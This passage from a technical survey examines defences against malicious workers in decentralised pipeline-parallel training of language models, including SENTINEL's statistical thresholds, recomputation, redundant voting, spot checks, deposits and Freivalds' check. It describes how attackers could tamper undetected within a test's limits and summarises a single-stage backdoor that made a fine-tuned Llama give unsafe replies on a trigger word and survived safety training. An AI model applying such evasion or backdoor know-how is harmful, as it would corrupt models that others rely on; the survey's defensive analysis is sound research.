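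The honest warm-up requires hardware that the organiser controls. For a model with 40 stages, the group suggests starting with 40 trusted machines, one per stage, and then admitting 280 volunteers. At the quoted worker price, the 40 machines cost $48.48 an hour, far more than the verifiers. However, they also train the model and keep it running when volunteers leave.

### Watching the loss, or a single batch

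A simpler statistic ignores the tensors and looks only at the results. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, describe such a check, called CLASP, for a pipeline whose participants earn rewards through a blockchain. The organiser sends each text along a random route and records the route and the final loss. The score of worker i is the average loss over the set S(i) of texts that the worker handled:

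score(i) = (1/|S(i)|) · Σ loss(k), summed over the texts k in S(i).

Workers who send false activations should have unusually high scores. Honest workers in the same layer as an attacker have lower scores than average, because none of their texts passed through that attacker.

The evidence for CLASP is a toy simulation with five layers of five workers each and no neural network. Losses had a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and an attacker on the route raised both by 10%. The 0.45 increase in the mean is more than twice the standard deviation, so it shows up after very few texts. If an attacker raised the loss by only 0.02, the difference would reach four standard errors only after the attacker had handled about 1,600 texts. IOTA's first release did not include CLASP.

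The method adds almost no overhead, but it depends on honest reporting of the losses, which Quinque and colleagues suggest verifying with extra checks. It would also struggle to detect false gradients. A worker can alter a text's gradient only after the loss on that text is known, so the damage appears in the losses on later texts, which may have taken other routes.

Neither CLASP's simulation nor SENTINEL's experiments included a backdoor such as the one that Ersoy and colleagues planted from a single stage. Researchers on split learning have built detectors for backdoors, though for image classifiers. Dou, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *SecureSplit*, compare the activations within one training round, with no history and no warm-up:

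1. The server compresses each activation to fewer dimensions with UMAP, a method that keeps neighbouring points close together.
2. It expands the result again with a nonlinear formula that exaggerates small differences.
3. It takes the median of each entry and finds the smallest distance from this median that covers at least half of the activations.
4. It widens this distance, by more when the activations vary little, and discards everything outside it.

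Dou and colleagues tested SecureSplit on four image datasets against five backdoor attacks and report that it protected the model better than seven other defences. Trimmed means and MultiKrum, borrowed from data parallelism, gave only limited protection. SecureSplit assumes that most activations are clean. In the setting they studied, each client holds different features of the same example, and the server combines the clients' activations before filtering them. SecureSplit therefore discards suspicious training examples without identifying the client responsible, so an attacker can try again in the next round.

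Backdoor attackers in split learning also adjust their activations to avoid such filters. *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026), which proposes another defence, cites the VILLAIN attack as an example. Most attackers in SENTINEL's experiments used a fixed method without such adjustments.

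## What can an attacker do who knows the statistical test?

An attacker who knows a threshold test can look for tampering that stays within its limits. SENTINEL caught every attacker in the one experiment its designers ran with attackers who knew the method, but those attackers do not seem to have aimed to stay within the limits. Cruder attackers have gone undetected without trying to evade the test, and raised the model's perplexity by up to 18% on C4. SENTINEL also needs an honest majority in every stage, which random assignment of workers often fails to provide when stages are small.

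### How much room the limits leave

The strength of a threshold test against an informed attacker depends on the most harmful message it accepts. In the four-number example from the previous section, the average was (1.0, −2.0, 0.5, 3.0), the correct activation was (1.4, −1.5, 0.1, 3.6), and the verifier accepted mean absolute differences from the average between 0.20 and 0.80. The correct activation differs from the average by 0.475. An attacker could instead send (1.6, −2.4, 0.9, 2.5), which has the right signs and also differs from the average by 0.475. Its entries differ from the correct ones by 0.75 on average, but the test does not detect this because it measures only the distance from the average, not the direction.

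The distance still limits how wrong an accepted message can be. By the triangle inequality, the error per entry is at most the correct activation's distance from the average plus the largest distance allowed, or 0.475 + 0.80 = 1.275. That is 77% of the average size of the correct entries (1.65). SENTINEL's other three measures narrow the attacker's choice further, but four distances cannot determine an activation with 16.8 million entries.

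Tighter limits would restrict tampering further, but could also reject activations from honest workers, which vary because they represent different texts. A test that accepts this normal variation may therefore also accept an activation that represents the wrong text. Values that look honest do not always pass, however. Dolatabadi and colleagues report high detection rates even for gradients that were only slightly out of date. They suggest stricter limits for early stages, where an alteration passes through more layers, but have not tested this.

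An attacker might also try to move the average. If a share γ of a stage's workers each alter their activations by at most ε, the average shifts by at most (1 − β)γε in one step and by at most γε in total, however long the tampering lasts. With two malicious workers out of eight and β = 0.9, the bounds are 2.5% of ε in one step and 25% in total. But the convergence proof assumes a fixed threshold, while SENTINEL recalculates its limits from messages it has accepted, so the proof does not rule out a slow drift that widens the limits.

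Knowing the rule for bans helps an attacker less. A worker that broke the limits only once every 101 steps would never collect the five violations that lead to a ban, because SENTINEL subtracts one violation after 100 clean steps. But SENTINEL replaces the gradients of each flagged batch, so the flagged messages would have little effect.

### The adaptive test

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested SENTINEL against attackers who knew how it computes its averages. The attackers kept their own running averages with the same β and sent false messages based on an older average, with some noise and a drift towards a fixed target. The test used the 0.6-billion-weight model and C4, and a quarter of the workers in each attacked stage were malicious. Without an attack, the loss was 3.821.

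| What the attackers altered | Loss without a check | Loss with SENTINEL | Precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 7.776 | 3.835 | 100% |
| Activation gradients | 7.777 | 3.818 | 100% |

The group concludes that SENTINEL resists attackers who know the defence. It argues that an attacker's own average includes only some of the data in the verifier's average, so the attacker cannot match it closely enough when most workers are honest. This reasoning may not hold for every attacker. Replicas of a stage have the same weights and process similar texts, so a worker could estimate the stage's average from its own correct messages.

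The result is good evidence that the test works against this particular imitation of the average, but weaker evidence that it works against an attacker who aims for the limits. The published description of the attack doesn't mention using the limits or checking whether a message would pass before sending it. The damage also suggests a blunt attack, since a loss of 7.78 is what attackers caused by sending random activations. A careful attacker would accept far less damage per step to stay undetected.

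The test also reused the settings of the main experiments, in which attackers start in groups of six. If that applied here, fewer than 5% of the 128 workers turned malicious at once.

A harder test would search for the most harmful alteration that passes all four measures, then report the damage at several thresholds. The study's closest test uses invisible noise, a method adapted from "A Little Is Enough" that keeps false values near the normal spread. SENTINEL was only partly effective against this noise in gradients.

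### Damage from attackers who did not try to hide

The gradient attacks that SENTINEL missed are the best evidence against the view of Dolatabadi and colleagues that undetected attackers do negligible harm. The table converts the final losses with SENTINEL switched on into increases in perplexity over an unattacked run without it:

| Alteration to activation gradients | C4 | FineWeb | OpenWebText |
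|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by −1 | 7% | 5% | 7% |
| 1% of signs flipped | 18% | 16% | 24% |
| 10% of signs flipped | 17% | 16% | 21% |
| 30% of signs flipped | 13% | 11% | 13% |

On OpenWebText, some of the damage may come from SENTINEL's bans on honest workers.

None of these attackers chose an alteration for its ability to pass the test, so their results give a lower bound on the harm possible within SENTINEL's limits. An attacker who searched for a better alteration could probably do more. The organiser might not notice, because the loss still falls during training and there is normally no clean run to compare it with.

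### Why convergence does not rule out a backdoor

The convergence theorem of Dolatabadi and colleagues guarantees only that training gets near a *stationary point*, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. In their summary of the theorem, they make the stronger claim that undetected attackers can move the final solution away from the optimum only by an amount proportional to the threshold. But a neural network can have many stationary points, and some may be far from the optimum.

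The loss is also an average over the training texts, so it contains almost no information about inputs that rarely or never occur in them. Suppose a trigger phrase appears in one training text per billion. A backdoor that raised the loss on those texts by 10 would raise the average loss by 0.00000001. These texts have an equally small weight in the gradient. Two models can therefore have practically the same loss and gradient even though only one responds to the trigger.

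Dolatabadi and colleagues designed SENTINEL to defend against disruption of training, and they list backdoors among the threats that remain.

### A backdoor from one stage

Ersoy and colleagues believe their single-stage backdoor, described in the first section, is the first such attack on pipeline parallelism. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on conversations about finance. They then gave the finished model harmful requests held out from training and used a second model, Llama Guard 3 8B, to classify whether its replies were safe.

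With the trigger word in the request, the backdoored model gave unsafe replies 94% of the time. A model fine-tuned without an attack did so about 20% of the time, possibly because fine-tuning itself weakens safety training. Without the trigger, the backdoored model behaved much like the clean one, and its validation loss was almost the same. After further safety training, the trigger still worked on more than 60% of the harmful requests.

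A cruder version of the attack caused a large spike in validation loss early in the run, and the safety training removed the backdoor. Monitoring the loss and repeating safety training can therefore stop some backdoors, but not the one from the more careful attack.

*Backdoor in the Middle*, a post from Gensyn, where the two lead researchers work, concludes that learning-based verification may provide no security against such an attack, because the usual training metrics stay normal. Ersoy and colleagues did not test that conclusion, since they did not run the attack against SENTINEL or any other defence. They also used one worker per stage, so the attacked stage had no honest replicas, whereas SENTINEL requires an honest majority.

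Honest replicas would make the attack harder in two ways. The verifier could compare the attacker's activations with an average that came mostly from honest workers, and the attacker's altered weights would have to spread to the other replicas through gradient or weight averaging. But the altered layers might change the activations by less than the normal variation between texts, and SENTINEL would then accept them. Neither group has tested which effect is stronger.

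The attacker must also know the model's starting weights and which layers it will hold. Ersoy and colleagues reply that participants need access to the weights anyway, and that an attacker could prepare for every possible stage with extra work. But their attack starts from an already trained model. SENTINEL was tested on models trained from scratch, where an attacker has no finished model to prepare with, so the 94% success rate may not carry over.

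### Trusted verifiers and limited collusion

SENTINEL gives no protection if the verifiers are dishonest. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that a SWARM-like system has to trust its trainers anyway, because a dishonest trainer could tamper with the training data directly. If volunteers had to run the trainers, the system would need a way to authenticate them, which they leave to future work.

Pluralis, where the group works, has since stopped routing messages through trainers. According to its *What is Agora?*, Pluralis sent batches from peer to peer in its 13-billion-weight run in September 2026. Its *Training Architecture* describes workers on untrusted hardware that send their output directly to a worker in the next stage, while a central service handles only coordination records. To use SENTINEL in such a network, the organiser would have to add verifiers to the route or let the receiving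 workers do the checking. In the second case, a dishonest receiver could accept false messages or accuse an honest sender.

The assumption of an honest warm-up is easier to justify. The group points out that projects commonly begin training on machines they control and let the public join once training is stable.

SENTINEL's designers first assume that malicious workers do not cooperate, then relax this assumption in their experiments. SENTINEL's precision fell when more than 60% of the attackers coordinated. With three malicious workers out of eight in each stage, that threshold is on average 0.6 × 3/8, or 22.5%, of the workers in a stage. Coordinated attackers can therefore reduce precision well before they make up half of a stage.

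### An honest majority in every stage

Because SENTINEL clears its flags when most of a stage's workers look unusual at once, its designers accept that a coordinated attack by a majority would pass as a natural change. The first section quoted their honest-majority lemma for randomly assigned workers. Its proof has four steps:

1. Treat each worker as malicious with probability q = b/(dp), where b is the expected number of malicious workers, p the number of stages and d the number of replicas per stage.
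2. Use Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a random count strays from its mean. The chance that at least half of one stage is malicious is at most exp(−2d(1/2 − q)²).
3. Multiply by p to limit the chance that this happens in any stage.
4. Require the result to be at most ε, the accepted risk of failure, and solve for b.

For eight replicas and 16 stages, this gives

b ≤ 64 − 32·√(ln(16/ε)).

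The right-hand side is positive only if ε is greater than 16/e⁴, or about 0.29. For any smaller risk of failure, the lemma gives no guarantee, even with a single malicious worker. At ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is −22.9. An organiser who accepted a 50% risk could tolerate only four malicious workers out of 128.

A negative result doesn't mean that random assignment will fail, because Hoeffding's inequality is imprecise for small groups. The exact chance is easy to calculate. If each worker is malicious with probability 25%, the chance that a particular stage has at least four malicious workers out of eight is

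Σ C(8,k) · 0.25^k · 0.75^(8−k), summed over k = 4 to 8, ≈ 0.114,

where C(8,k) is the number of ways to choose k workers from eight. The chance that at least one of 16 stages loses its honest majority is then

1 − (1 − 0.114)^16 ≈ 0.86, or 86%.

If exactly 32 of the 128 workers are malicious, the chance is about 91%. Counting only the 13 stages that the SENTINEL experiments exposed to attack, it is 79% with independent draws. The risk falls quickly when fewer workers are malicious:

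| Chance that each worker is malicious | A particular stage loses its majority | At least one of 16 stages does |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 8% |
| 15% | 2.1% | 29% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 60% |
| 25% | 11.4% | 86% |

The main SENTINEL experiments fixed the number of malicious workers in each attacked stage, so their results for 25% malicious workers apply to an even spread of those workers, which random assignment rarely produces.

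Dolatabadi and colleagues reply that assuming 25% to 37.5% of workers are malicious is normal in this field and represents a worst case, not an expected one. They list eight earlier studies that assumed between 18.75% and 47%. They also say that detection is nearly perfect when there are fewer attackers, but the experiment they cite varied how many attackers acted at once. Their general point is fair, and the table shows that eight replicas can be enough if only a few per cent of the workers are malicious.

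An organiser could also keep one trusted worker in every stage, which the group recommends for reliability. Four of the other seven workers would then have to be malicious to break the majority. If each of those seven is malicious with probability 25%, the chance that some stage fails drops from 86% to 69%. By the lemma, 60 replicas per stage would keep this risk below 1% at the same malicious share, but 16 stages would then need 960 workers.

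Alternatively, the organiser can supply most of the machines. A Pluralis dashboard showed the company operating 92% of the computing power at one point in its 8.6-billion-weight run. That makes a malicious majority less likely, although the figure does not give the number of workers in each stage. The protection would weaken as volunteers took over more of the work, and Avraham and colleagues expect long runs to attract some people who join to disrupt them.

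A stage can also lose its honest majority during the run if honest workers leave or SENTINEL bans them by mistake. In a stage with five honest workers and three malicious ones, two wrongful bans would leave three of each, and the honest-majority condition would no longer hold.

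## What does it cost to catch tampering by recomputing the work?

Repeating a worker's calculation shows what its message should have been, so a checker can catch alterations that look statistically normal. Repeating every calculation increases total computation by between a third and 100%. Repeating a random sample takes far less computation and still catches persistent tampering, but it misses most brief attacks.

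### Each stage repeats its predecessor's work

Lu and colleagues designed a defence for a single pipeline, where there are no replicas to compare. Each stage holds a copy of the previous stage's layers as well as its own. Let h(s) be the output of stage s. In a pipeline of six stages, as in their experiments, stage 4 checks stage 3 like this:

1. Stage 3 sends its output h(3) to stage 4, together with the input h(2) that it supposedly used.
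2. Stage 2 also sends h(2) directly to stage 4, over a "jumping connection".
3. Stage 4 checks that the two versions of h(2) are equal.
4. Stage 4 runs h(2) through its copy of stage 3's layers and checks that the result equals h(3).
5. If both checks succeed, stage 4 runs its own layers on h(3). Otherwise it alerts the organiser, who can restart the iteration.

Without the jumping connection, stage 3 could invent an input, process it correctly and send both tensors, and the check in step 4 would still pass.

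An alert from stage 4 can mean that stage 3 sent a false output, that stage 4 raised a false alarm, or that stage 2 sent different versions of h(2) to stages 3 and 4. To rule out the third case, Lu and colleagues add a central server, which they assume is honest. Every stage sends its output to the server once, and the server passes both h(2) and h(3) to stage 4. Then only stage 3 or stage 4 could be at fault.

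The server skips both suspects, stages 3 and 4, and passes h(2) straight to stage 5 instead of restarting. The idea comes from stochastic depth, a training technique that randomly leaves out layers. Skipping stage 3 also prevents stage 2 from updating its weights, because stage 3 holds a copy of stage 2's layers and every copy has to stay identical to its original. One alert therefore freezes stages 2, 3 and 4, half of this model, for that iteration. If an attacker tampered in every iteration, those layers would never train.

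With this defence, Bloom-7B reached a perplexity of 27.9 on arXiv abstracts under the forward attack, compared with 818 without it. Skipping also gave a lower training loss than restarting for most iterations. However, the plots leave out the attacked iterations and show loss by training step rather than computing time.

### Does it detect every attack?

Lu and colleagues state that their method detects attacks with 100% probability. They infer this from the logic of the checks and did not test detection separately. The argument holds under their assumptions that only one stage is malicious, the server and the first and last stages are honest, and honest results match exactly.

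If each stage checks only the previous stage's calculation, two neighbouring attackers can defeat the check. Suppose stage 3 sends a false output h(3), and stage 4 doesn't report it but processes it correctly. Stage 5 repeats only stage 4's calculation, so it finds no error. In a 16-stage pipeline whose first and last stages are honest, if each of the other 14 workers is malicious with probability 5%, the chance of at least one pair of malicious neighbours is about 3%. At 25%, it is about 51%.

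A malicious checker can also do harm without altering any tensor. If stage 4 raises a false alarm in every iteration, the server keeps skipping stages 3 and 4 and can't tell from the alerts which of the two is malicious. A trusted machine could find out by repeating stage 3's calculation, but this would take additional computation.

The assumption that recomputed results will match exactly is doubtful even in the group's own set-up, which mixed four types of GPU. Different chips can round the same calculation differently, so a working system would need to tolerate some mismatch, which an attacker could exploit.

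The paper works out the check for the forward pass and says that the backward pass mirrors it. Stage 4 could reuse its copy of stage 3's layers for the backward check. It has h(2) and the activation gradient that it sent to stage 3, so it can compute the gradient that stage 3 should send to stage 2.

### Computation, memory and traffic

By the usual estimate, the forward pass takes a third of the computation in training and the backward pass two thirds. The backward pass divides about equally between activation gradients and parameter gradients. The cost of checking every message therefore depends on how much of this the checker repeats:

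| What the checker repeats | Extra computation | Training speed on the same machines |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 33% | 75% |
| Activations and activation gradients | 67% | 60% |
| Parameter gradients as well | 100% | 50% |

The last row is necessary because the checker has to keep its copy of the layers up to date, even though neighbouring stages never exchange parameter gradients. The checker can either compute the updates itself or receive new weights from the stage it is checking. If it receives them, a dishonest stage could send weights that contain a backdoor, and every later check would pass. A checker that computes its own updates would detect the single-stage backdoor of Ersoy and colleagues, because the attacker's outputs would no longer match those of the correct weights.

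The copies also take up memory. In the eight-worker example, a stage has 6.4 GB of weights, 6.4 GB of gradients and 12.8 GB of AdamW optimiser state, for a total of 25.6 GB before activations. A second full set doubles this to 51.2 GB. To admit the same graphics cards, an organiser would have to halve the size of each stage, which would roughly double the number of boundaries that activations cross.

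Each worker also downloads two activations per sequence instead of one. A stage must finish the check before it starts its own work, so each sequence takes longer to pass through the pipeline.

Dolatabadi and colleagues report that recomputing the work halves throughput, to 6,483 tokens per second from 12,966 with SENTINEL. They call the comparison conceptual, and the lower figure is exactly half the higher one, so it appears to be calculated rather than measured. It also assumes a different scheme from Lu and colleagues' design, in which every worker trains and also checks its neighbour. In Dolatabadi and colleagues' version, 160 of the 320 workers train and the other 160 duplicate that work. The two schemes would have the same throughput only if each check repeated all of the neighbour's work, including the parameter gradients. Repeating just the forward pass would leave about 9,700 tokens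 per second.

Unlike checking neighbours, pairing replicas needs no extra memory, because the second worker already holds the right layers. But the comparison also gives duplication perfect precision and recall, which pairs alone cannot guarantee. When two results differ, the organiser needs a third calculation to tell which is wrong. If three of a stage's eight workers are malicious and the organiser pairs all eight at random, each attacker has a 2/7 (29%) chance of being paired with another attacker, and the two could then agree on a false result.

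On a fixed budget, duplicating all the work halves the amount of training. In the SENTINEL experiments, training six times as long lowered the loss on C4 by 0.474. If each doubling contributed equally, halving the training would raise the loss by about 0.18. The most harmful gradient attack that SENTINEL missed on C4 raised it by 0.17. Full duplication would therefore raise the loss about as much as the attack it prevents, though it would also stop attacks that nobody has tried yet.

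### Voting among redundant workers

If three workers repeat the same calculation, two honest ones can outvote a malicious one, so training can continue without a pause. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) proved in *DRACO* that tolerating any s malicious workers with no error requires at least 2s + 1 workers per gradient on average. In their simpler method, groups of 2s + 1 workers compute the same gradient, and a trusted server takes the majority result from each group. This produces the same model as training without attackers.

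That guarantee requires much more computation because s counts the malicious workers in the whole system. With five attackers among 45 workers, each gradient needs 11 copies. When Chen and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-152 under these conditions, computation rose from 1.64 to 20.81 seconds per step. The whole step took only 2.3 times as long, 68 seconds instead of 30, because communication took up most of the time. The increase would be closer to 11-fold in a run where computation takes up most of the time.

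*DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) divides the workers at random into small groups and takes a majority vote in each. Attackers will still win some votes, so it then applies a robust averaging rule to the winning gradients. The tests also used 45 workers and five attackers, but in groups of three, so each worker did three times the computation instead of 11 times. Attackers get a majority in an average of 0.43 groups out of 15. Against the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, voting first raised an image classifier's accuracy from 44% to 86% when the averaging rule was the median, and from 45% to 80% when it was MultiKrum.

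The main theorem for DETOX requires groups of at least five workers, fewer than one malicious worker in 40, and random placement. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy (2020) note in *ByzShield* that an attacker who knows the groups can choose which workers to corrupt, and that corrupting four is enough to win two of the 15 votes. ByzShield therefore gives each worker several tasks and assigns them so that the same workers rarely share more than one. In simulations, this cut the share of corrupted gradients by an average of 36% compared with earlier methods. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (2022), which builds on ByzShield, also concludes that redundancy is not enough without careful assignment.

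All three methods vote on parameter gradients at a trusted server. In a pipeline, the vote would have to take place at every boundary, because the next stage needs a correct activation before it can start. Suppose 5% of workers are malicious, 14 stages are exposed, and three randomly chosen workers repeat each calculation. Attackers who agree on a false result win a given vote with probability

3 · 0.05² · 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

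About 90% of texts (0.99275^14) then pass through all 14 stages unaltered, compared with 49% without voting. With 25% malicious workers, only 9% pass through unaltered, even though the computation has tripled.

Gupta and Vaidya (2019), in *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning*, reduce the computation needed by separating detection from correction. If at most f workers are malicious, f + 1 copies of a gradient always include one from an honest worker, so any false copy produces a disagreement. The organiser requests f more copies only when there is a disagreement, to find the correct value and identify the workers that sent false ones. It removes those workers from the run, so this extra step happens at most f times. For f = 3, a normal step needs four copies instead of DRACO's seven, which is still a lot of computation when no worker is cheating.

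### Checking a random sample

The organiser can instead check only some of the messages. Suppose it checks each one independently with probability q, and every check is reliable. One false message escapes with probability 1 − q, and k false messages all escape with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^k.

| Share of messages checked | 5 false messages | 20 | 100 | 300 |
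|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Rechecking a fraction q of the work adds at most q times the original computation, so a 1% check adds about 1%. The size of an alteration doesn't affect the chance of catching it, as long as it exceeds the checker's tolerance. Spot checks would therefore catch a worker who flips 1% of the signs in every gradient, which SENTINEL missed completely, but they would probably miss five messages of pure noise, which SENTINEL would flag at once.

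Whether an attack counts as brief depends on how many messages it alters, not how long it lasts. A middle-stage worker that handles 256 sequences per step, as in the earlier Agora example, sends 512 messages. If it alters them all, a 1% check has a 99.4% chance of catching it within one step.

This figure assumes that the checker can pick any message with little extra work, which is rarely true. To repeat one calculation, the checker needs the input and the weights that the worker held at that moment. For a 6.4 GB stage, downloading the weights takes about eight and a half minutes at 100 megabits per second, compared with five seconds for the activation. Downloading the weights once and checking many messages from the same worker and step takes much less time per message. But then q is the share of steps that the organiser checks, and k is the number of steps with tampering. If the organiser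 checks 1% of steps, a worker who ruins all 512 messages in one step and then stops tampering has a 99% chance of escaping detection.

Dolatabadi and colleagues object that occasional checks may come too late. This objection is strongest when the organiser applies each update before the checks are finished, since catching the attacker afterwards does not repair the weights. The organiser could delay the update, which slows training, or save the weights regularly and go back to an earlier version, which discards work. Neither helps against false messages that no check catches. However, the published experiments mostly kept their attackers active until a defence removed them, so they provide little evidence about how well a model recovers from a handful of false messages.

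A group of attackers can also share the risk of being caught. If 24 workers each send five false messages, checking 1% of messages has a 70% chance of catching at least one worker, but on average it exposes only 1.2 of the 24.

Gupta and Vaidya analyse a version for data parallelism in which the organiser checks all workers in randomly chosen steps. If a malicious worker tampers in a share p of the steps, it remains undetected after t steps with probability at most (1 − qp)^t. The share of computed gradients that actually contribute to training is at least

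1 − q · 2f/(2f + 1).

With q = 10% and up to three attackers, at least 91% of the work is useful. But if each attacker tampers in 5% of the steps, a given attacker has up to a 61% chance of remaining undetected after 100 steps. Until the organiser finds the first attacker, about 13% of all updates contain an undetected false gradient.

Gupta and Vaidya accept these early errors because the method eventually converges to a minimum from any starting point. That is reasonable for problems with one good solution, but a neural network has many, and a backdoor may remain after the worker who planted it starts behaving honestly. Gupta and Vaidya also suggest checking more often when the loss is high, with a weight of 1 − e^(−loss) on avoiding false updates. This rule suits a loss that approaches zero. A language model's loss may stay above 3 for the entire run, which would keep the weight above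 0.95 and nearly constant.

A sampling scheme works only if workers commit to their results before they learn which messages the organiser will check, as in the system of Gorbunov and colleagues.

### What a penalty changes

A worker who wants money weighs the saved computation against the risk of losing some. Let w be the payment per message, c the cost of computing it honestly, and D a deposit that the worker loses if a check fails. An honest worker earns w − c per message. A cheat who sends random numbers, at almost no cost, earns (1 − q)w − qD on average. Honesty pays better if

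q(w + D) > c, or D > c/q − w.

If a worker is paid 1 cent per message, computing it honestly costs 0.8 cents, and the organiser checks 1% of messages, the deposit has to exceed 79 cents to make cheating unprofitable. Without a deposit, the organiser would have to check more than 80% of the messages. The threat of expulsion can serve as a deposit if the worker expects to earn enough by staying. At a profit of 0.2 cents per message, a worker who expects to send another 400 messages has about 80 cents to lose. Expulsion only works if the worker cannot return under a new name.

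The calculation assumes that honest workers never fail a check. If rounding differences made 1% of honest results fail, an honest worker would lose about 0.008 cents per message on average, or 4% of its profit. That average loss may be tolerable, but a volunteer is unlikely to accept losing 79 cents through no fault of their own.

For a saboteur, the deposit is part of the price of an attack. A saboteur who sends five false messages has a 4.9% chance of losing 79 cents, an expected loss of less than 4 cents. Anyone willing to pay more than that to damage the model will go ahead. A larger deposit raises the price but also excludes volunteers who have a graphics card and little cash. Deposits can therefore make sparse checks sufficient against free riders, but protecting against sabotage still depends on catching the false messages.

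### What running networks check

IOTA, which runs on the blockchain network Bittensor, relies on random recomputation. Quinque and colleagues described the design shortly before its planned launch in June 2025. Participants called miners each train a part of the model, a central orchestrator directs them, and validators check them:

1. At a full synchronisation, when all miners of the same layers share their weights, a validator copies the state of a randomly chosen miner.
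2. The miner trains as usual and uploads its activations and activation gradients. It does not know that a validator is following it.
3. The validator repeats part of the miner's forward and backward passes and compares the results by cosine similarity.
4. The miner receives a score equal to the number of backward passes it completed successfully. The score counts towards its pay for a fixed period and then expires.

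A miner that fails the check loses pay. The paper also mentions penalties for miners who request activations and do not process them, but it describes no deposit. Losing pay may be enough to deter a free rider. Since a miner earns only from periods in which a validator followed it, cheating in half of all periods should halve its expected pay, which makes cheating a worse choice than honest work as long as honest work is profitable. Losing pay does not deter a saboteur, who can use its earnings from honest periods to fund the periods in which it cheats.

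Cosine similarity is a weak test on its own. It measures the angle between two tensors and ignores their length, so a gradient multiplied by 100 still scores a perfect 1 against the original. Flipping a random 1% of the signs lowers the score only to about 0.98. Whether the test catches that change depends on the threshold, which Quinque and colleagues do not give.

A validator also has to download a lot of data to follow a miner. In Pluralis's 7.5-billion-parameter model, one layer's weights and optimiser state take up 2.4 GB, according to Snewin. For a stage of eight layers, a validator would need 26 minutes to download 19.2 GB at 100 megabits per second. IOTA's simulations suggest synchronising several times an hour, so that scores can expire within ten hours without making pay too erratic. To keep up with that schedule, a validator for a model of this size would need a much faster connection.

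IOTA checks the merging of weights separately. It divides the weights into one piece for each pair of miners, and both members of a pair average the same piece, so their results should agree. With 50 miners, each one shares a piece with each of the 49 others, so a miner who merges dishonestly disagrees with nearly all of them and is easy to identify. If ten miners are dishonest, 45 of the 1,225 pieces (3.7%) are assigned to two dishonest miners, who could agree on a false average. The comparison checks only the averaging. If a miner contributes false weights, both partners will average them correctly and agree.

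Quinque and colleagues call their results preliminary. They report no detection or false-alarm rates for IOTA's validators, so the paper describes what they are meant to check but not how well the checks work.

Pluralis's public runs, Node-0 and Agora, checked participants' software instead of repeating their work. Node-0, which had 303 active participants, removed workers who failed two averaging rounds in a row, but this rule dealt with unreliable connections, not false results. Snewin's account of the run gives no figures on tampering.

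Node-0 also shows why recomputation is harder on the open internet than in a fixed grid. Averaging often failed for some workers, and in some rounds a worker exchanged gradients with only 10% of its peers. New workers could join with weights up to five rounds out of date. As a result, honest replicas of the same stage sometimes held different weights and would have produced different outputs from the same text. To repeat a worker's calculation, a checker therefore needs that worker's exact weights, rather than those of another replica, and evidence that the worker arrived at them honestly.

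Covenant-72B's validator measures only how much an update lowers the loss, which takes a few forward passes instead of repeating the 30 training steps that produced the update. Because this test doesn't check whether the update was computed correctly, one that lowers the loss and also plants a backdoor could still earn a good score.

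## Can a result be checked for less than it cost to compute?

A checker can test the product of two large matrices with a tiny fraction of the arithmetic needed to compute it, and matrix products make up most of the work of training a transformer. The overall saving is smaller because the checker must still repeat the other operations and needs intermediate results that workers do not normally send.

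### Freivalds' check

The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published the method in 1977. Suppose a worker multiplies matrices A and B and reports the result C:

1. The worker hands over C and can no longer change it.
2. The checker draws a vector r of random numbers.
3. The checker multiplies B by r, and then A by the result, which gives A(Br).
4. The checker multiplies C by r and accepts C if Cr = A(Br).

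A correct C always passes. For example, let A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8], where semicolons separate rows. The correct C is then [19 22; 43 50]. If r = (2, 5), then Br = (40, 54), and both A(Br) and Cr equal (148, 336).

Let D = C − AB be the error. C passes only if Dr = 0. If C is wrong, some row of D has a nonzero entry in some column j. Whatever the other entries of r are, at most one value of r(j) makes that row's product with r zero. If the checker draws each entry of r from a set S, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/|S|. With k independent random vectors, the bound is 1/|S|^k. It does not depend on the size or pattern of the error, so an alteration that looks statistically normal is as easy to catch as noise. The bound assumes exact arithmetic. With rounding, the checker needs a tolerance, which lets very small errors through.

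Multiplying two n by n matrices in the usual way takes n³ multiplications, and the check takes 3n². For n = 4,096, the full product takes 68.7 billion multiplications and the check takes 50.3 million, about 1,365 times fewer. This size is realistic because the activation for one sequence in the eight-worker example is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and a layer multiplies it by weight matrices at least that wide.

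The saving in time is much smaller than the saving in multiplications. In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) found that checking was only four to eight times as fast as computing for matrices of up to 2,048 by 2,048 inside a secure processor. The multiplication count suggests a factor of more than 300 at the largest size, even with two random vectors. This is probably because multiplying a matrix by a vector uses each matrix entry only once, so the processor spends most of its time fetching numbers from memory. For small matrices, these reads can make the check slower than direct computation, as *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) points out.

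### Which parts of a transformer it covers

If a layer multiplies its input X by weights W to get Y = XW, the backward pass consists of two more matrix products. Writing dY for the derivative of the loss with respect to Y, and ᵀ for a matrix with its rows and columns swapped, they are

dX = dY·Wᵀ and dW = Xᵀ·dY.

The first is an activation gradient and the second is a parameter gradient, so the check works on both. Attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another, also multiplies matrices. It scores a *query* from each token against *keys* from other tokens, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and uses the weights to average a third set of vectors, the *values*.

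| Operation | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by weights, in attention and feed-forward layers | Freivalds' check | Freivalds' check, for both gradients |
| Comparing queries with keys, averaging values | Freivalds' check, if the worker stores the scores | same |
| Softmax, normalisation, activation functions | checker repeats them | checker repeats them |
| Adding a layer's input to its output | checker repeats it | checker repeats it |
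| AdamW weight update | none | checker repeats it |

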